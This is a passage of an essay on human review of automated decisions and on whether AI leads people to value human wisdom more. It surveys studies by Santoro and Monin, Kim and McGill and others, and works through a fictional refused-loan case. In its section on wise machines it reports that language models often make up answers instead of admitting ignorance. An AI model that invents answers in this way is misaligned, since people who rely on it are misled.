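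Green's claim is too pessimistic as a general statement about people. The hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores, and about one bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm. But those successes support his proposal, because nobody could have predicted from the job description which reviewers would succeed. However, testing takes time and money that a small town may not have, and in the meantime the agency keeps using its old procedure, which may never have passed a test either. If the new tool is better, going without it harms people, as it did in Flint when the city stopped using its model for finding bad pipes. A test full of planted errors may also overstate how well reviewers will do at work, where errors are rare. The tests should therefore be proportionate to the stakes, and a tool that could wrongly stop thousands of people's benefits should have to pass one.

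### Review as a route of appeal

Even a reviewer who would fail Green's test can be useful on appeal, because the person affected has already picked out the case for review and may supply new facts. Article 22 of the GDPR protects this role by letting people give their side and contest a decision.

For example, suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. An officer who reviewed every refusal would find that one in ten was wrong. If 20 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with 60 of the other 900, one appeal in four is justified. If the appeals officer then grants 16 of the 20 justified appeals and 6 of the 60 unjustified ones, she corrects 16 errors and adds 6. The share of wrong refusals is higher among appeals only if wrongly refused people are more likely to appeal. Huq doubts that they are, but a bank could test this by rechecking a random sample of refusals.

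In this example, 80 people remain wrongly refused because they never appealed, so offering an appeal can't excuse a defective system. To appeal, people also need to know what to contest. The EDPS wants organisations to explain automated decisions well enough for those affected to understand, review and challenge them. California's law gives a dismissed employee a person to contact and a description of her data, but it doesn't create a right to appeal.

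Green's proposal is compatible with a right of appeal. An agency can test a system and its reviewers before adopting the system, and still hear objections from people whose circumstances the tests didn't cover.

### One refused loan

Elena, a fictional self-employed carpenter in an EU country, asks her bank for a €12,000 loan to buy a van. A credit agency gives her a score of 41 out of 100, partly because its records show an unpaid electricity bill at her address. The bank's software recommends refusing anyone who scores below 50. The loan officer has 120 files that day. He sees Elena's score but not the entries behind it, and he needs his manager's permission to lend to anyone below 50. He confirms the refusal after 40 seconds. In the past year the bank refused 97% of applicants who scored below 50.

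| Test | Relevant facts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lender draw strongly on the score? (SCHUFA judgment) | It refused 97% of applicants below 50 | The score is itself an automated decision, and the credit agency owes Elena information about its logic |
| Did the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data? (European regulators) | He needed permission and couldn't see the entries | The bank's refusal also counts as solely automated |
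| Could the overseer interpret the output and override it? (AI Act, from December 2027) | His screen showed only a number, and he couldn't override it alone | The system's design and the bank's staffing are both open to challenge |
| Did he have enough time? (EDPS) | He had four minutes per file and used 40 seconds | He can't have read the file |

None of this entitles Elena to the van. The bank might argue that automated refusals are necessary for entering into loan contracts, and the refusal could be lawful if a court accepted that. The bank would then have to let her speak to a person and contest the decision. Elena learns from the credit agency about the electricity bill, which belongs to the previous tenant. She sends a tenancy agreement showing that she moved in later. A second officer, who is allowed to lend below the cut-off, reads it and approves the loan. If the bill had been Elena's,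 the review would still have been meaningful if the same officer had listened carefully and refused the loan.

The bank could improve its first review by showing officers the entries behind each score and giving them ten minutes per file. With those changes, an officer would have seen the unpaid bill, but it would probably have confirmed his view that Elena was a bad risk, because nothing in the file showed that the debt belonged to someone else. The credit agency still has to correct its records, or the next lender will receive the same score.

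## Whether AI makes people value human wisdom more

A law can require an employer or a bank to involve a person, but it can't make anyone value what that person contributes. Some writers hope AI will lead people to value it by showing them what machines can't give them. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis approved in January 2025, says the arrival of AI prompts a call for "a renewed appreciation of all that is human".

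The Vatican is urging people to respond this way, not predicting that they will. The same paragraph quotes the French novelist Georges Bernanos, who feared that more and more people were learning from childhood to want only what machines can give. It also warns of "digital reductionism", in which people set aside whatever they can't compute, then forget it or decide it doesn't matter. A school that records test scores but can't measure a teacher's patience might slowly stop looking for patience when it hires.

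In the note's closing paragraphs, the Vatican argues that wisdom matters more as machines improve. People can now look up almost anything, but knowing something doesn't settle how to use it, and greater power gives them more to answer for. They need what Francis called "wisdom of the heart", the ability to see how the parts of a situation fit together and how decisions lead to consequences. The Vatican says people can't get this from machines and regards it as partly a gift of God. A reader without religious faith could still accept that more powerful tools require better judgement, but people may not value wisdom more just because they need it more.

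In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Shannon Vallor makes a secular appeal for people to reclaim their ability to decide what they should become, which records of the past can't do for them. She compares AI systems to mirrors because they reflect patterns in what people have already written and done. She worries that people will mistake the reflection for a mind and come to think of themselves as inferior machines.

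Others have described less hopeful reactions. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote of "Promethean shame", which *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* describes as the shame people feel before the perfection of the machines they have made. *Artefacts of Change*, a philosophical paper on humanoid robots, suggests that such robots may start a continual search for what makes humans special, or lead people to see themselves as mechanisms.

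For AI to help preserve human judgement in this way, the contrast with machines would have to change which human traits people value most. That change would have to reflect the real worth of those traits and not just wounded pride, and it would have to lead people and institutions to keep using human judgement when a machine is quicker and cheaper. Some of these conditions can be met without the others. For example, a hospital manager might sincerely admire a nurse's compassion and still replace her night shift with monitoring software.

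### An article about AI and an article about trees

In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported five studies with 5,111 participants on how news of AI affects people's idea of human nature. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main ones. Santoro and Monin first asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of 20 human attributes. People saw only a small gap between humans and AI on ten, including using logic and language, remembering things and forecasting the future. They saw a large gap on the other ten: having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, desires, a personality and relationships, being moral and spiritual, and feeling happiness and love.

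About 800 other people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees, and then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that people don't associate with machines. In a later study, simply telling participants that AI was improving had the same effect.

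This is good evidence that a reminder of AI can change what people say about human nature, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about wisdom, which was not on the list. Practical wisdom draws on both groups of attributes, since a wise judge must reason and foresee consequences as well as care about what is right. An attribute can also be essential to being human without being desirable in a decision-maker. Humans have desires, for example, but a defendant would not want the judge's desires to influence the sentence.

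In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin also say that they ran the studies in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. They ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by news of AI's progress.

### Machines that seem to feel

AI can also make people seem less human. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) argue that when a machine seems to understand and express emotions, people credit it with something like a human mind and begin to group it with humans. Because they still think it has less of a mind than a person does, this grouping lowers their idea of what people in general are like. Kim and McGill call this effect "assimilation-induced dehumanization".

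In their first study, 195 people watched a video of the same humanoid robot either dancing or running an obstacle course. They then judged proposals to give factory workers meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, house them in tiny capsule rooms, and track their movements with wristbands. Those who had seen the robot dance thought it had more of a mind and supported the proposals slightly more (3.0 versus 2.6 on a seven-point scale).

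In the second study, the effect reversed among participants who also read that the robot had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. All 451 participants then rated how far people in general lack human qualities, such as depth or self-restraint. Higher scores in the table mean that participants saw less humanity in people.

| | Robot dancing | Robot running an obstacle course |
|---|---|---|
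| Abilities comparable to a human's | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Superhuman vision as well | 2.83 | 3.16 |

A dancing robot made people seem less human when its abilities were ordinary, but more human when it could also see X-rays. Kim and McGill attribute this to how people use examples. People rate themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with a moderately athletic celebrity, but less athletic after thinking of Michael Jordan, because he is too extreme to count as someone like them. Similarly, people contrast humans with a robot that has superhuman senses.

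The kind of ability mattered too. In a study of 651 people, reading about an AI therapist that responds to subtle emotions made participants see less humanity in others, but reading about an AI system that makes medical diagnoses did not. This helps reconcile the results with Santoro and Monin's. News about machines that calculate and reason may lead people to emphasise feelings and relationships, but that contrast is harder to draw with a machine that seems to have feelings. The two teams also asked different questions, since someone can consider love more essential to being human and still think that the average stranger has little depth.

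Kim and McGill also tested real choices. They told 280 people either that AI could respond to emotions with remarkable empathy or that it couldn't truly understand them. On a scale from 0 for an object to 100 for a fully mature human, the first group rated AI higher than the second did (41 against 27) and an ordinary person lower (78 against 83). Everyone then read about harsh working conditions at Amazon's warehouses and chose whether they would want a gift card from Amazon or the retailer Costco if they won a $25 prize. In the first group 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% in the second. Kim and McGill take this as a sign that the first group cared less about the workers. But reading a glowing article about AI might also make a technology company more attractive.

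Current chatbots could lead people to value human wisdom more or less. They give sympathetic replies like the AI therapist's, but they also have far more knowledge than any one person. Nobody has shown that such knowledge sets a machine apart from people as clearly as X-ray vision did.

### People who use chatbots

Experiments with real chatbot answers suggest that people's views of themselves and of humanity can move in opposite directions. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), participants answered questions about the ability to act and the ability to feel, before and after seeing a language model's answers. Afterwards, they rated their own abilities higher but considered both abilities less uniquely human. The study had 133 participants, according to a summary by the psychologist who blogs as pilyoung. Some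 of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice.

People who think more highly of their own judgement after using a chatbot may not think more highly of their doctor's. This matters for human review, where patients, claimants and defendants have to value someone else's judgement.

Teenagers who use AI more also see a smaller difference between AI and people. Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024 for *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*. On average, the teenagers rated humans 8.7 out of 10 for the capacity to feel and AI 2.7. Heavier users rated AI higher but did not rate humans lower. The survey can't show whether using AI changed their views or whether teenagers who already saw AI as humanlike used it more. Its measure of AI use also included unlocking a phone with one's face,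 which is unlikely to make anyone reflect on human nature.

One result does fit Kim and McGill's account. Pan and colleagues asked the teenagers how much they attribute minds to nonhuman things, for example whether they think the wind has intentions. Teenagers who attributed minds to such things more rated AI higher and humans lower.

Most people still see a wide gap between humans and AI. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities and considered ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. But a Psychology Today discussion of newer research by Jacobs and colleagues suggests that as people use chatbots, they may come to see them less as tools and more as social actors.

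Longer experiments provide little evidence that chatbots make people either value or neglect one another. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but the study did not randomly assign that perception, so it may not have caused the difference.

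A larger experiment followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. According to Fortune (2026), people thought their conversations with AI chatbots went better than they would have with a human, but the chatbots may have left them lonelier. If so, people can miss human company and still rate a conversation with a chatbot more highly. Neither experiment measured whose advice people would trust on a serious decision. The Oxford Internet Institute is now studying how prolonged use of language models affects people's expectations of other humans and their willingness to help or harm them.

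### Real value or wounded pride

Even if AI makes people value human traits more, they may be choosing whichever traits flatter them. Monin points out that when people compared themselves with animals, they defined humanity by language, reason and logic. Now that machines are good at these things, people emphasise feelings and relationships. On this view, people keep redefining what makes humans special, and they would do so again if machines acquired a sense of humour.

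Santoro and Monin's results fit only part of this objection. They had expected participants who read about AI to say that logic and language were less essential to being human, but the participants didn't. They gave more weight to the other group of attributes without giving less to these, which we wouldn't expect if they were simply giving up attributes that no longer set humans apart from AI.

Comparing people with machines can also reveal value that was there before. When a clinic replaces its receptionist with a booking system, the staff may discover that she used to notice which patients seemed confused and ask a nurse to speak to them. Nobody had listed this as part of her job. The staff noticed it because the system didn't do it, but it would have mattered just as much if the system could.

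One way to tell pride from appreciation is to ask whether people would still value a trait if machines acquired it. Professional Go players kept competing, and played better, after programs surpassed them, so an activity can keep its worth when humans are no longer the best at it. For wisdom, another test is whether people care about its quality. Someone who cares about the defendants has reason to distinguish the bail judges who improved on the algorithm from the much larger number who made its results worse, while someone who defends human judgement out of pride does not.

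Feeling threatened by machines can also make people less generous to one another. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by Adam Waytz and colleagues in which people who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies. Asking people to imagine a robot taking their job made them more likely to say that immigrant workers should lose their jobs first. These people may have cared more about their own group without caring more about humanity.

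It is harder to say what people value when they prefer the same words from a human. *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI created more emotional closeness than humans did in deep conversations when participants believed the AI was a person. Participants felt less close when they knew they were talking to a machine. Readers who didn't know the source also rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people.

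The value of some words depends partly on who says them, so these results don't necessarily show prejudice against machines, even though the words themselves were no worse. A letter of apology loses its point if the person who did the harm knew nothing about it. A patient who wants somebody to share the burden of deciding whether to stop treatment has a similar reason to care who is speaking.

People who have tried both chatbots and human therapists sometimes describe what the chatbots lack. *A bridge, not a destination* analyses YouTube comments about AI and therapy. One commenter, who had taken the same problems to ChatGPT and a human therapist for a year, wrote that the chatbot felt like "talking to a plastic person" and that the therapist was much better at knowing which questions to ask. Another said that she had started to heal because her therapist was horrified at what had happened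 to her as a child. A better chatbot might learn which questions to ask, but it could perhaps only describe the horror that the second commenter needed from another person. People who comment on such videos aren't typical patients, so the comments show what some people value but not how many do.

### Machines built to be wise

If people value human wisdom only because machines lack it, engineers might one day remove that reason by building wise machines. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) propose in *Imagining and building wise machines* that engineers should try. They define wisdom by its function, which is to help people with problems that analysis can't solve. Such a problem may involve values that nobody can put on one scale, such as money and family loyalty, have outcomes that are impossible to list, or be unlike anything the person has met before.

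Johnson and colleagues divide strategies for such problems into two levels. Object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb ("avoid the worst case") and stories about how a situation might unfold, help people decide what to do. Metacognitive strategies, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, help people manage their object-level strategies. A wise person checks whether she has the facts a rule of thumb needs, chooses between conflicting rules, and stops when the result looks absurd.

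Their example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She could trust her own judgement or ask a much more junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, and both are sensible rules. She recognises what she doesn't know and asks the colleague. She then considers whether anything unusual about the patient limits how far the colleague's knowledge applies, and accepts the colleague's view.

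Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems are weak at this second level. Language models often make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. The paper was last revised in May 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so this may describe current systems less well. Johnson and colleagues suggest developing tests of wisdom, training models in wise reasoning and redesigning them to support metacognition. They expect a wiser AI system to handle unfamiliar situations better, explain itself better and cooperate more easily with people.

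A wise machine might not think as people do. People use many mental shortcuts partly because their attention and memory are limited, and a computer could consider far more. But computing costs money, and shortcuts also work for machines when information is missing, so human and machine wisdom might turn out to be similar.

The proposal makes it risky to defend human judgement by claiming that wisdom is uniquely human, because a definition of wisdom as a set of strategies doesn't limit it to people. But one of the psychological models that Johnson and colleagues review also requires moral grounding, including concern for the common good. Aristotle would call a machine with Daphne's strategies but no concern for the patient merely clever, and the Vatican would say it lacked wisdom of the heart. Whether that missing concern matters depends on the decision, as it did with the two therapy patients.

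Wiser machines could also make human reviewers more useful. A CT tool that detected when its readings were unreliable could direct the radiologist to the scans that most need her attention, though she would still have to watch for errors it made with high confidence.

### Who people say should decide

When asked directly, people usually say they want humans to make serious decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reported nine studies covering medicine, law, driving and war. People objected to machines making moral decisions even when the decisions turned out well. One of the more promising ways to make the machines' role acceptable was to have them advise a person instead of deciding. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor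 relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment.

These answers predate most people's experience of chatbots, and they may depend on beliefs that are changing. Bigman and Gray found that people objected partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. If using chatbots leads people to see them as more able to think and feel, that objection should weaken, even if the machines are no wiser.

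More recent surveys find that attitudes vary with the task and the country. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Americans are most likely to trust a human assisted by AI for low-risk, often creative work, such as making films. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. AI experts and the public also have very different expectations of how AI will affect healthcare. People who prefer human decisions may therefore be drawing on their experience of doctors and officials as much as on any settled view about wisdom.

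The surveys also don't describe the human decision-maker. Someone who says that a person should decide her benefit claim probably imagines an official who reads it. She might answer differently if the choice were between a program and an official who had only four minutes for each file.

### What people do

Some people already let AI act for them in small matters. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reports that 16% of people surveyed had used AI systems that act on their behalf without human intervention in the past six months. Respondents most preferred such systems in familiar, low-risk situations, and 36% would prefer AI to apply discounts at the checkout automatically. More than half of the roughly 18,000 respondents named faster service and lower costs as the main advantages, according to EY's *AI could increasingly take over decision‑making from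 humans* (2026). EY is a consultancy that advises companies on AI, and the survey relies on people's own accounts of what they do.

People can let AI decide a checkout discount and still want a human judge. It is harder to tell whether they act on what they say about serious matters. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that many people say they check AI answers against other sources, especially on health or politics. Yet in a study by Shaw and Nave, people who consulted a chatbot while solving puzzles followed about four in five of its wrong answers. People may well be more careful about their health, since taking the wrong medicine matters more than getting a puzzle wrong. But many developers who said they reviewed AI-generated code carefully also admitted to approving some agent actions without a close look, even though those actions could delete their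 files.

Such people may be sincere. Someone can prefer a human decision and still accept the machine's answer because it comes first and checking it takes effort. A patient who would rather see a doctor may use a chatbot tonight if the next appointment is in three weeks. She wanted an answer soon, so her choice reveals little about whose judgement she would prefer if both were available.

For most consequential decisions, the bank, hospital or agency chooses whether a human or an AI decides, not the person affected, and it has to pay for human judgement. If an agency decides 10,000 claims a year and an official who costs £30 an hour spends ten minutes reading each one, the reading costs £50,000. Survey respondents can ask for a human decision without paying for it. Researchers would learn more by telling them the cost and the delay, or by offering claimants a real choice between a quick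 automated decision and a slower human one.

Monin expects employers to seek out interpersonal skills more as AI spreads, and he thinks teachers and carers may gain respect and pay. His studies measured opinions about human nature, so this remains a prediction. If it comes true, it could also make human judgement more expensive. A private clinic might advertise an hour with an experienced doctor while a public one sends patients to a chatbot. The people a mistake would hurt most would then be the least likely to have a person check the AI's advice.
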